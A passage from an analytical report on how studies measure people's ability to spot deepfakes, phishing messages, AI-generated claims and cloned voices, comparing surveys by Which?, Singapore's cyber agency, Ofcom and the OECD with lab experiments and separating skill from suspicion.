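The consumer organisation Which? (2026) tested whether people could tell deepfakes from genuine videos, using four videos from social media. Two were deepfakes that led to phishing websites, and two were genuine. In March 2026, 514 UK adults each watched three of the four, chosen at random. Which? reported that 70% failed to identify all three correctly.

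| Videos judged correctly | Participants | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30% | 12.5% |
| Two | 41% | 37.5% |
| One | 21% | 37.5% |
| None | 8% | 12.5% |

The average participant got about 1.9 of the three videos right, an accuracy of 64%. Everyone saw at least one fake and one genuine video, so nobody could get all three right by giving the same answer each time. The sample is large enough to rule out guessing as the reason for the 30% figure, which has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

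That margin accounts only for the choice of participants. The score also depends on the choice of videos, and adding participants would not make up for having only two deepfakes. Which? considered a fake advert for the pharmacy chain Boots the more convincing of the two. Two fakes of that quality might have produced a considerably lower score.

Videos taken from real scams are what people actually encounter, but the tester has to establish whether each one is fake. Which? sent eight videos that it considered fake to a detection team at Kingston University, whose tools conclusively identified only three as fake. A separate expert had time to analyse three of the eight and concluded that all three were fake, although the Kingston team had identified those same three as real. A tester therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the video looks, such as Boots's confirmation that the pharmacy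 advert was fake.

Which? had recognised that advert as fake mainly because it did not come from Boots's verified page. People can use the same clue in daily life, but a test that shows only the clip removes it. Such a test may underestimate people who habitually check who posted something. It may also overestimate people who would never look closely at an advert unless a researcher asked them to.

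### More phishing caught, more genuine messages rejected

Singapore's phishing test, unlike its deepfake test, has results from two surveys. The share of respondents who identified every phishing item rose from 38% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. Koh reports that the share who correctly sorted all the phishing and legitimate content fell from 24% to 13% over the same period.

The people who sorted everything correctly are among those who caught every phishing item, so subtracting the first share from the second gives the share who caught all the phishing but rejected something genuine.

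| Respondents who | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted everything correctly | 24% | 13% |
| Caught all the phishing but rejected something genuine | 14% | 53% |
| Missed at least one phishing item | 62% | 34% |

Among people who caught all the phishing messages, the proportion who also accepted every genuine message fell from 63% to 20%. If Singaporeans had simply become better at telling the two apart, this proportion should have risen.

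The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also reported that more than eight in ten respondents identified phishing content in 2024, while fewer than five in ten identified legitimate content. Rounding these to a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50 gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.84 and a criterion (c) of about −0.42. These values describe a group with modest skill and a clear tendency to answer "phishing". They are illustrative and do not estimate any individual's ability, because they come from rounded figures that pool many people and items.

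A change in suspicion alone can move the two scores in opposite directions. In a test with three phishing and three genuine messages, people with a d′ of 0.84 and a neutral criterion would catch each phishing message 66% of the time and accept each genuine one equally often. About 29% would catch all three phishing messages, and 8% would get all six messages right. If they become more suspicious and their criterion moves to −0.42 while their d′ stays the same, the share who catch all the phishing rises to 51%, but the share who get everything right falls to 6%.

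The actual changes were larger, and differences between the tests may account for part of them. The 2022 survey used two phishing emails, down from eight in 2020, to make room for text messages (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *CSA's 2022 Survey Shows Increase in Respondents' Perceived Likelihood of Falling Victim*, 2023). The 2024 test covered text messages, emails and websites. If the new phishing items were more obvious, more people would have caught them all without becoming more skilled or more suspicious.

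A longer list of genuine items would also make a perfect score rarer, but length can't explain the whole fall. In 2022, 63% of the people who caught all the phishing accepted every genuine item, so at least 63% of them accepted each one. People who missed some phishing were presumably no more suspicious. In 2024, respondents accepted genuine content less than half the time. Either people had become more suspicious or the agency had chosen genuine messages that looked more like scams. Publishing the results for each item in both years would help to separate these explanations.

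In Koh's article, Vladimir Kalugin of the cybersecurity company Group-IB offers another explanation for the trends, which is that scams have become more sophisticated, with attackers now using AI to imitate well-known brands and write with perfect grammar. But better phishing alone should lead people to miss more of it, and respondents missed less. Kalugin's explanation works only if people also became warier, perhaps because they had heard that scams were improving.

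More suspicion may still be worthwhile, since someone who doubts a genuine message may only need to phone the bank to check it. The agency's chief executive advises people to stop and check with trusted sources before acting. A respondent who follows that advice might label an unfamiliar but genuine message as phishing in the test but check it in daily life and then pay the bill. Kalugin warns that people may instead delay or abandon ordinary tasks because they no longer trust the messages they receive. A test with only two answers can't show whether a respondent would check the message or give up on the task.

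The setting probably adds to the suspicion. People who know they are answering a cybersecurity survey have good reason to expect phishing, and they may accept far more of the genuine messages they get on an ordinary day.

### Ofcom's four groups

Ofcom includes practical tests in a survey of internet users. According to its technical report, 3,081 members of an online panel took part in October and November 2024. Ofcom marks the answers to four of the tests as right or wrong. In these tests, respondents had to explain why David Beckham was promoting a watch on Instagram, explain why certain links appeared at the top of a Google search, choose a response to a scam email, and judge whether a social media profile was genuine.

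For each test, Ofcom combines the result with the answer to a related confidence question to sort respondents into four groups: "confident and able", "confident and not able", "not confident but able", and "not confident and not able". Ofcom regards confident people who fail as potentially vulnerable because they may make mistakes without realising that they need help. It is also concerned that able people who lack confidence may feel unsafe online and use the internet less than they could.

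On the scam email, 84% of respondents were confident, 83% responded safely, and 14% were confident but responded unsafely. Subtraction shows that about 70% were confident and responded safely, 13% responded safely but were not confident, and 3% were neither confident nor safe. Roughly 17% of confident people responded unsafely, compared with about 19% of those who were not confident. Given the rounding, that difference could easily be zero.

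The other tests produce much the same result. If confidence were unrelated to ability, the share of people who were confident but failed would equal the share who were confident multiplied by the share who failed. The actual shares are very close to this product.

| Test, 2024 | Confident | Did not pass | Confident and not able, if unrelated | Confident and not able, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
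| Scam email | 84% | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Paid promotion on Instagram | 82% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Sponsored search links | 82% | 49% | 40% | About 40% |
| Fake profile | 76% | 24% | 18% | 17% |

These calculations are approximate, partly because Ofcom gave some tests only to users of search engines or social media. Still, they mean that the size of the "confident and not able" group adds little information beyond how many people were confident and how many failed. Confidence may still be a useful guide to ability, because luck on a single-item test can hide a real link between the two.

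The same arithmetic explains why the share of people who were confident but failed on the scam email rose from 12% in 2023 to 14% in 2024. The share of all people who failed rose from 14% to 17%. If 84% of people were confident in both years, and confidence was unrelated to ability, the confident group that failed would have grown by the same amount. The increase is therefore not separate evidence that Britons are becoming more overconfident.

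### One email, always a scam

The share of people who responded safely to the email fell from 88% in 2022 to 83% in 2024. If the earlier samples were about as large as the 2024 sample, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than two percentage points between two years. The fall is therefore probably real, at least among people who join online panels.

The 2025 result is harder to compare. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports 82% but describes this year's trends as only "indicative" because its methods changed. Even without that change, a one-point fall would be too small to interpret.

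The email test measures something narrower than general resistance to scams. Respondents see an image of a message that appears to come from a parcel company. They pass if they say they would, for example, delete it, report it or block the sender, and fail if they say they would reply or click a link. Ofcom doesn't include a genuine delivery email for comparison, so someone who deletes every message from a courier would pass. The decline since 2022 could therefore mean that people have become worse at recognising scams, or merely less suspicious.

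Ofcom included one genuine item elsewhere in the 2024 survey, a Facebook post from the consumer advice site MoneySavingExpert. In the post, a customer named Deborah described recovering £61,700 from her husband's lost pension. Among social media users, 42% thought the post was genuine, 39% thought it was not, and 19% were unsure. Over half of those who doubted it or were unsure questioned Deborah's story.

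Ofcom chose not to mark these answers as right or wrong. It argued that some scepticism is healthy, and that someone who ignored the post might miss useful information but would not expose their money or personal data. That is a reasonable way to rank the two mistakes by harm. However, the genuine post is still useful for measurement because it shows when people reject something real, which the email test does not. If Ofcom repeated such items every year, it could see whether people who reject more scams also reject more genuine messages.

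The email test also records only what respondents say they would do. A respondent reading a single email in a survey has time to think and risks nothing by answering "delete". Participants in Ofcom's long-running interviews worried about scammers reaching them when they were stressed or not concentrating, and a survey can't reproduce those conditions.

Ofcom's description of the items doesn't suggest that AI made any of them. The email came from the parcel company DPD's page about phishing, and the fake profile used pictures from the photo library Pexels. Most people who rejected the profile cited its offer to "make loads of ££££ from beauty hacks", and about half cited a web address full of seemingly random characters. A scammer using a chatbot could easily avoid both signs. The tests may measure habits that protect people against AI-enabled scams, such as not clicking links in unexpected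 messages, but success on them is weak evidence that someone would doubt a cloned voice.

It is also unclear which survey items stayed the same. Ofcom used the same survey approach from 2021 to 2024, and according to its technical report, results can be compared where the questions remained consistent. Ofcom compares the email results from year to year, which suggests that this test changed little. If respondents saw the same email each year, better-written scams can't explain why more respondents failed the test.

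### Which age group does best

In 2024, internet users aged 65 and over did best on the email, with 92% responding safely, compared with 70% of those aged 25 to 34. People aged 16 to 24 did best on the fake profile. They identified it correctly 86% of the time, compared with 73% for those aged 65 and over and 70% for those aged 45 to 54. The youngest group did best on the profile again in 2025, with 88%.

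Familiarity with social media can explain at most part of the second result. People over 65 use social media less than younger people do, yet 86% of them recognised that a company had paid for the Beckham post, compared with 68% of those aged 16 to 24. They also did better on sponsored search links, by 59% to 37%. General suspicion doesn't explain the pattern, because the email and the profile were both fake and a group that rejected everything would have done well on both.

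The ranking of age groups therefore depends on what the test includes. Older people would appear to need training most if the test were mostly fake profiles, and people in their twenties and early thirties would if it were mostly scam emails. Respondents aged 15 to 24 in Singapore were also worse than others at identifying phishing emails, so the email result may not be unique to Britain.

The results for older Britons also leave out many of the people who may need the most help. About 21% of those over 65 have no internet access at home, and Ofcom gave these tests only to members of online panels. According to its technical report, such panels tend to include too few infrequent internet users. Ofcom compensates by giving more weight to those who take part, but older people who join a survey panel may still be more at ease online than others their age who rarely use the internet.

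## International tests and country rankings

Singapore's cyber agency and Ofcom used different items and different scoring rules, so their results can't show whether Singaporeans or Britons are harder to deceive. An international test gives people in every country the same items. The OECD did this with written claims in its Truth Quest survey, which ran in 21 countries in January and February 2024.

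### How Truth Quest worked

The OECD began with more than 25,000 fact-checked claims about the environment, health and international affairs. It removed duplicates, claims about the participating countries, and claims on widely known or controversial subjects, such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Lesher and colleagues then tested 170 claims on 538 people in the United States to choose the final set. The false claims included disinformation, misinformation (falsehoods that people share unknowingly), contextual deception (true facts presented misleadingly), propaganda and satire. The final database had 66 claims, 12 of them written by GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The published results cover 54 claims, 36 false and 18 true.

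A polling company recruited between 1,503 and 2,053 people in each country, mostly from opt-in panels of people who had signed up to take surveys. It used quotas and weights for characteristics such as age, gender, region, education and income to make each sample resemble the national population. Respondents first said how confident they were that they could recognise false content. They then chose an avatar and saw 28 claims, each laid out like a social media post with a photograph. They could open more text, "like" a post or flag it, and had to judge each claim true or false. They knew they would see both true and false claims, but not in what proportion.

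On average, people judged 60% of the claims correctly. They recognised 61% of the false claims and 56% of the true ones. Satire was the easiest kind of falsehood to recognise (71%) and misinformation the hardest (54%). Country averages ranged from 54% in Brazil to 66% in Finland.

Confident people scored 61% and unconfident people 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confidence was also a poor guide to scores across countries. Japan was the only country where fewer than half of respondents felt confident, yet its average score was 62%. Young adults were 18 percentage points more confident than people over 65, although scores rose slightly with age.

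### Skill and suspicion in the country scores

Two-thirds of the 54 claims were false, so a participant who saw true and false claims in that proportion and answered "false" every time would score 67%, one point above the Finnish average. A country could therefore rank higher just because its people are more suspicious of all claims.

The published averages allow a rough check. The table's rejection rates for Finland and Japan are estimated from each country's overall score and its score on true claims. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) describe each group as a whole, and a negative c means a tendency to answer "false".

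| | Overall score | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 countries | 60% | 56% | 61% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Finland | 66% | 56% | About 71% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Japan | 62% | 51% | About 67% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Finns accepted as many true claims as the average respondent and rejected more false ones, so they seem to have been more skilled. Japan's above-average score came more from suspicion, since its respondents accepted fewer true claims than those of any other country. Americans accepted the most true claims, 63%, but the United States finished in the bottom third, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news*. That ranking suggests an overall score of 58% or 59%. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the United States and Japan would have scored about the same.

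Small differences between countries may also reflect the choice of claims. Suppose a typical claim is 10 points easier or harder in one country than in another for reasons unrelated to skill, such as what has been in the local news. Over 54 claims, most of these differences would cancel out, but they could still leave a gap of almost three points between two equally skilled countries. A gap of that size could explain the order of the countries in the middle, but not Finland's 12-point lead over Brazil.

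Edda Humprecht, a communication researcher in Jena, told Swissinfo that the country differences were "rather small and should not be overemphasised". Humprecht and Daniel Vogler of the University of Zurich also criticised the OECD for not disclosing which claims people saw. Without that information, outside researchers can't check whether a few unusual claims account for a country's position.

### Twelve texts by GPT-4

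People judged 68% of the AI-written claims correctly. They recognised 74% of GPT-4's disinformation, 10 percentage points more than for human-written disinformation, and 63% of its true claims, 7 points more than for human-written ones.

This result depends on only twelve claims written by GPT-4, four on each of three themes. People judged the claims about the environment correctly 77% of the time and those about health 75% of the time. They judged the claims about international affairs correctly only 53% of the time, below the average of 59% for that theme. The advantage therefore came from the eight claims about the environment and health.

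The OECD also made little effort to have GPT-4 write convincing falsehoods. The prompt defined disinformation and asked for two short, surprising claims, one true and one that fitted the definition. Staff made only cosmetic edits, such as changing capital letters, to imitate mass production without human involvement. A propagandist could instead generate dozens of versions and keep the most believable. Lesher and colleagues suggest that the model may have repeated familiar patterns, and that its safeguards may have made its falsehoods easier to spot. Selection may have contributed too, since the OECD tested the human-written claims before choosing among them but did not do this with GPT-4's. The 68% comes from 12 unpolished texts from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how people would judge AI-written text now.

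Truth Quest tested whether people could judge if claims were true, not whether they could tell who or what wrote them, and it included no deepfakes or scams. Readers could easily miss this in the OECD indicator based on it, *Ability of adults to identify online disinformation created by generative AI*, because the indicator's description lists deepfakes as a form of disinformation. Truth Quest contained only six false claims by AI, all of them text.

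The last claim each person saw tested the effect of labelling. It was true and written by a human, but it was labelled as AI-generated. People accepted 55% of these claims, almost the same as the 56% for true claims in general. The rate was 59% among respondents who expected AI to improve their lives and 52% among those who did not. In Finland this gap was 21 percentage points.

Lesher and colleagues attribute the gap to the label, because people with positive and negative views of AI had nearly equal overall scores (59% and 60%). But people who like AI may accept more claims of every kind, which would raise their score on true claims and lower it on false ones. Comparing the two groups on true claims without a label would show whether that explains the gap.

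### AI-generated images, audio and video

For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2024), Frank, Herbert and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China whether images, audio recordings or texts were made by a human or a machine. They ran the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most participants were more or less guessing, and in all three countries they tended to mistake AI-generated items for human work. The study is now mainly of historical interest because generators have improved so much. It also illustrates how a very hard test can hide differences between countries. If nearly everyone guesses, the countries will score about the same even if their people differ in skill on easier fakes.

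A newer comparison comes from the Veriff survey whose British results Tarre reported. Veriff sells identity checks, so it benefits when people conclude that they can't trust what they see. In February 2026, the polling company Kantar showed 16 visuals, half of them real, to 1,000 adults in each of three countries: the United States, Britain and Brazil. The fakes included AI-generated images and videos as well as face swaps. According to Veriff's *Most Americans can't tell a deepfake from reality* (2026), Americans averaged 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. In one pair of videos showing women, 70% picked the deepfake as the real one.

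Veriff calls the American average of 0.07 "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing", which looks wrong. If the scale runs evenly from −1 (no correct answers) to 1 (all correct), that score means people got about 53.5% right, and 1,000 people guessing at random would almost never average that high. About 56% of Americans also scored above chance, and only 30% scored below it. As a group they had some skill, but far too little to rely on.

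### Media and AI literacy in PISA 2029

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Its 2029 edition will add media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the assessment, expects it to cover more than 90 countries and economies.

The first draft of the plan for the new test appeared by February 2026 (Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework* (2026) announced it that month). In it, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, divide media and AI literacy into five competences:

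- reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly
- accessing and using digital content and tools
- analysing and evaluating content
- participating and collaborating online
- creating content

Some of the proposed tasks are short. Students might decide whether an image is an advertisement, or whether AI generated it, and explain their answer. Other tasks could ask them to recognise a phishing email or choose whether to share a post.

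In a longer example, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a news item to verify. The student searches a simulated web, opens several pages and considers who published them. They then report whether the news is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, and attach supporting sources. A task like this can record how students check a claim as well as whether they reach the right answer. Truth Quest let people open more text about a claim, but not search a simulated web.

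The overall score will cover much more than resistance to deception. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recommend spending a quarter of the assessment time on analysing and evaluating, and a quarter on creating content. A student who makes good videos and collaborates well could therefore partly make up for poor judgement of sources. The time is also short. OECD's *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026) allots two hours to all four subjects, with the aim of dividing the time fairly evenly between them in larger countries. That would leave an average of about half an hour per student for media and AI literacy, including seven or eight minutes for analysing and evaluating. With at least 6,300 students in most countries, this could be enough for a national average, but the results would be of very little use to a student or a school.

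The OECD plans to revise the tasks and the descriptions of each competence level after a pilot and a field trial. It intended to submit a final draft of the technical standards to PISA's governing board in October 2026. The OECD scheduled the PISA 2025 results for September 2026, so on a similar timetable the first results on media and AI literacy would come out in the second half of 2030. They will describe 15-year-olds, who rarely control a company's bank account or a pension.

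### Rankings built from proxies

Some country rankings involve no test of deception. Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) ranks 41 European countries by their potential to resist disinformation, using fixed weights to combine existing statistics. An expanded version adds six countries outside Europe.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Press freedom, as scored by Freedom House | 20% |
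| Press freedom, as scored by Reporters Without Borders | 20% |
| PISA reading score | 30% |
| PISA science score | 5% |
| PISA mathematics score | 5% |
| Enrolment in tertiary education | 5% |
| Trust in other people | 10% |
| Online political participation | 5% |

Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands lead the Media Literacy Index with 71 points out of 100, and Kosovo comes last with 16. Open Society Institute – Sofia, which publishes the index, describes its components as predictors of media literacy and warns that education has no simple causal effect on whether people believe falsehoods.

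The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the ranking. Japan has excellent PISA scores but middling scores for press freedom, so it has 60 points to Switzerland's 66. If half the weight on press freedom went to education, Japan would have about 66 and Switzerland about 64.

Individual proxies can also be misleading. Greece gets 100 points for a tertiary enrolment rate of 167%, which is possible because the measure divides the number of students of any age by the size of one age group. Luxembourg gets 0 for a rate of 21%, although many of its young people study abroad.

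The 2026 edition also appears to contain a data error, which seems to account for most of the two largest improvements in the ranking. Its annex gives the Netherlands a PISA reading score of 501 and Montenegro a score of 459. In the OECD's published results for 2022, 501 is New Zealand's score, 459 is the Netherlands', and Montenegro's is 405. The mathematics and science scores show the same pattern, so several rows of the table have probably shifted. With the right scores, the Netherlands would have about 65 points instead of 71, and Montenegro about 33 instead of 44, close to their 2023 totals of 64 and 32.

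Open Society Institute – Sofia compares the index with two sets of survey results. People in higher-ranked countries tend to be more worried that Russia's invasion of Ukraine threatens their own security, and less likely to avoid the news. Neither comparison tests whether people can judge if something is false. Concern about Russia also depends on geography and history. Georgians, for example, are very concerned, although their country ranks near the bottom.

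Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst chose a different set of conditions in *Resilience to Online Disinformation* (2020). They expected countries to be more vulnerable if politics is polarised, populist communication is common and trust in the news is low. They expected the same where public broadcasting is weak, audiences are fragmented, many people get news from social media and the advertising market is large, which makes false stories more profitable. They used these conditions to sort 18 Western democracies into groups instead of giving each condition a fixed weight. A resilient group included northern European countries, while southern European countries and the United States fell into two vulnerable groups. The framework does not use PISA scores, which make up 40% of the Media Literacy Index.

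### Comparing a ranking with a test

The expanded Media Literacy Index and Truth Quest have 18 countries in common. For six of them, the reported Truth Quest placings are precise enough to compare.

| Country | Place among the 18 in the index | Place among the 18 in Truth Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 |
| Norway | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Switzerland | 5 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 2 or 3 |
| United States | 12 | Between 14 and 17 |
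| France | 15 | Between 14 and 17 |

The two rankings agree closely on Finland, Norway and France, but Switzerland falls from fifth place to last. Swissinfo points out that the Swiss had a reputation for resisting dubious information, because frequent referendums give them practice in weighing opposing arguments. Their average score of about 58% is only two percentage points below the overall average, so the difference in rank exaggerates the difference in performance.

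Lesher and colleagues found no significant correlation between Truth Quest and PISA scores, which casts doubt on an index that relies so heavily on PISA. But with about 20 countries, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link could easily have gone undetected. PISA also tests teenagers, while Truth Quest tested adults, most of whom left school long ago. The 18 countries in both Truth Quest and the index all score between 51 and 71 on the index, so it might still distinguish Finland from Kosovo, which did not take part in Truth Quest.

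Close agreement would show that the proxies predict how well adults judge short written claims. It would not show that press freedom or schooling causes the difference, because rich countries tend to have more of both, along with much else that might help. It also would not show that people in high-ranking countries are harder to defraud with a cloned voice.

Disagreement wouldn't prove the index wrong either. Good newspapers and broadcasters may protect people by keeping false stories from reaching them, and a test that shows people false stories can't measure that protection. To find out whether the index does, researchers would need to compare it with how often people in each country encounter false stories and act on them.

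### Whether a score means the same in every country

A fair international test gives equally skilled people the same chance of getting an item right wherever they live. Psychometricians call a failure of this condition differential item functioning. For example, a claim about dengue fever would probably be easier to judge in Brazil, where the disease is common, than in Finland. Translation can have the same effect if it makes a false claim sound clumsy or removes a clue.

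The OECD left claims about the participating countries out of Truth Quest, which reduced the advantage of local knowledge. This also excluded much of the disinformation that matters most to each country, including falsehoods about its own elections and politicians. The test's claims are therefore easier to compare across countries but less typical of what people see at home.

The OECD tested the claims and the full survey only in the United States before translating them for the other countries. Satire is likely to cause problems in translation, since humour depends on language and local convention. Finns recognised 82% of the satirical claims as false and Brazilians only 57%, the largest gap between countries for any kind of content. But leaving out satire would reduce Finland's lead over the 21-country average only from six points to about five.

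The results for true claims written by GPT-4 are harder to explain by skill alone. Brazil and Colombia had the lowest overall scores but were among the best at recognising these claims as true, while Finland was among the worst. People in some countries may be more inclined to answer "true". The claims or their translations could also have been more believable in some countries.

The samples may also differ, since people who join survey panels may be less typical of internet users in some countries than in others. Quotas for age or education can't correct for panel members who are unusually interested in news or puzzles.

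PISA has stricter procedures. Under the OECD draft standards, its field trial has to collect at least 200 responses to each item in a country's main test language, and at least 100 in any other language used by at least 5% of the target population. The trial is meant to reveal items that work badly or are poorly translated. But the percentage of correct answers to an item has a margin of error of about seven percentage points with 200 responses and about ten with 100, so smaller differences between languages could go unnoticed.

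Test questions on media and AI literacy may also be harder to translate than mathematics questions, because the right response to a message depends on what a country's banks, schools and government offices normally send. If banks text links to their customers in one country but never in another, a bank text containing a link would deserve more suspicion in the second country, even if the translation were perfect.

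## Controlled experiments on detecting synthetic faces, voices and video

Surveys of whole populations have time for only a few minutes of testing. In a controlled experiment, researchers can show each participant dozens of items and change one condition at a time, such as whether participants know to look for fakes. But the participants are often students or volunteers, so experiments are better for learning what affects detection than for measuring how well a country's population detects fakes.

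### What the studies average

The meta-analysis *As good as chance* (Diel et al., 2024) combines the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average detection accuracy was 55.5%, with a confidence interval from 48.9% to 62.1%.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
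| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |

Diel and colleagues describe detection as at chance level because all these intervals include 50%. The intervals are just as compatible with modest skill, and the one for audio is so wide that it rules out very little. The averages are now mainly of historical interest, since every fake in them dates from 2024 or earlier.

Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. They found an average of 56.1% and concluded that people perform above chance. The two averages are almost the same, but the conclusions differ because the second average was precise enough to rule out guessing.

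Neither average is a good prediction of what the next study will find, because a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual studies can fall far outside it. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier video experiments with accuracies from 58% to 89%, and one in which participants detected 71% of "easy" deepfakes but 25% of "very difficult" ones. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that they measured performance in such different ways that their results were hard to compare.

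Both meta-analyses found higher accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection, with 65% against 56% for Diel and colleagues and 62% against 56% for Stockner and colleagues. These gains aren't all due to training, because Diel and colleagues included experiments in which people had help from AI or saw caricatures that exaggerated a deepfake's flaws. Someone who does better with such help may be no more skilled without it.

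### Why one test gives 54% and another 85%

Detection accuracy varies between experiments. In two recent ones that used still images of people, the average was 54% (Pavão, 2025, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*) and 85% (Kim and Kim's portrait study).

| | Pavão | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| AI images | The most realistic of several Midjourney attempts, chosen by hand | A ChatGPT-4o and an Imagen 3 recreation of each of 70 photographs |
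| Genuine images | Photographs of men and women from a large web collection | Face portraits from the photo site Flickr |
| Participants | 165 volunteers, mainly from personal networks, social media and professional contacts | 1,664 volunteers, recruited through online communities and social media |
| Before the test | | Four practice portraits with the answers |
| Items per session | 20 | 20 |

The choice of items is the most likely reason for the gap. Pavão deliberately kept the hardest cases and argues that this is realistic, because people who post AI images online also pick their best attempts. Accuracy on individual images still ranged from 26% to 87%, so a different selection from the same 120 images could have produced a much higher or lower overall accuracy.

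Participants also did much worse on Pavão's genuine photographs (56% correct) than on Kim and Kim's (86%). Choosing better fakes can lower accuracy on genuine photographs too, because viewers who can't tell the two apart must guess about both.

The other differences between the experiments seem too small to explain a gap of 31 points. Volunteers who like this sort of game may be better at it, but both experiments relied on volunteers. Nearly half of Kim and Kim's participants were in their twenties. When Kim and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that accuracy fell from about 88% in that group to 66% among people in their sixties. Weighting each decade of age from the twenties to the sixties equally would give an average of about 79%, which is a better guess at how adults in general would do but is still far above 54%.

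Accuracy also varies with how the material is presented. In the portrait study, people on computers scored 3.7 points higher than people on phones, but they had chosen their own devices, so the screen may not fully explain the difference. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), accuracy fell after researchers sent images over the internet or re-digitised them. Participants were somewhat or very certain in 52% of their answers about the original images, but in only 23% of those about the re-digitised ones. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, participants judged 56% of a set of videos correctly with sound and 51% without it.

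Feedback probably accounts for a few points at most. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) told participants the answer after each of 32 speeches. Accuracy rose by 0.12 points per speech, or about four points over the whole test. It didn't rise significantly in two further experiments without feedback. Kim and Kim's four practice portraits may have taught people more than four speeches would, because the portraits included an example from each generator in the test.

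### Errors on fakes and errors on genuine items

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether people mistake fakes for real or real recordings for fake. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 1,901 undergraduates 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them deepfakes. The students judged 75% of the genuine videos correctly but only 50% of the deepfakes. In a companion experiment with 200 faces, 2,203 undergraduates correctly identified 67% of the real faces and 31% of the fake ones. The deepfakes came from older datasets and generators, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well people detect current fakes, but the tendency to mistake fakes for real is still informative.

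Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, used newer material. They showed 973 American adults silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% of the videos correctly, almost exactly the share they had predicted on average.

The table compares these results with those of the other experiments. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) come from each group's overall rates, except for Xue and colleagues, who calculated them for each participant. Their rates in the table are estimates from the average d′ and c across participants. A positive c means a tendency to answer "real".

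| Test | Fakes judged correctly | Genuine items judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 31% | 67% | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Several media, *As Good as a Coin Toss* | 39% | 65% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Images, Pavão | 52% | 56% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Videos, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 50% | 75% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Videos, Xue and colleagues | About 62% | About 64% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
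| Portraits, Kim and colleagues | 85% | 86% | 2.1 | 0.0 |

Participants in the two video experiments had nearly the same ability to tell fake videos from real ones (sensitivity). Those in Xue and colleagues' experiment caught more of the fakes, 62% compared with 50%, mainly because they were more inclined to answer "AI".

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also ran a detection program on their videos. It flagged 83% of the deepfakes, far more than the students did, but correctly classified only 14% of the genuine videos, so its overall accuracy was 49%.

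Many researchers describe a general tendency to believe that content is real, and Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy on real faces than on fake ones. But the tendency depends on the material. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested images that people might submit as legal evidence, participants wrongly rejected 51% of real receipts and missed 29% of synthetic ones. For pictures of damaged electronics, they rejected 31% of the real images and missed 43% of the synthetic ones. These rates imply similar sensitivity (d′ of about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics), but people leaned towards "fake" for receipts and towards "real" for electronics. The same public could therefore look suspicious in a test made up mostly of receipts and trusting in one made up of damaged electronics.

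### Cloned voices

Voice experiments can measure whether listeners recognize that a recording is AI-generated, or whether they mistake a clone for the person it imitates. Barrington and colleagues (2025) measured both, using clones of more than 200 speakers. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

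The 80% figure is more relevant to a scam call from a supposed relative. The scam depends on whether the target believes the voice is the relative's, and most people who answer the phone aren't wondering whether AI made it. A survey that tested only whether people can identify AI-generated voices wouldn't measure how often they mistake a cloned voice for that of someone they know.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 529 speakers of English or Mandarin correctly classified 73% of recordings as genuine or fake. The fall from 73% to 60% could mean that clones have improved, but the recordings and the task also changed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) lists many results between 60% and 80%, one of 42%, and one of 16% for recordings that mixed genuine and fake speech.

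Scores well below 50% can't come from guessing and suggest that listeners rely on misleading cues. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and average accuracy was again below chance. Participants listened for hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current speech generators can imitate, and they often mistook human recordings for artificial ones. Advice to listen for a flat, robotic delivery could therefore make people less accurate than if they guessed.

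### Warnings and attention

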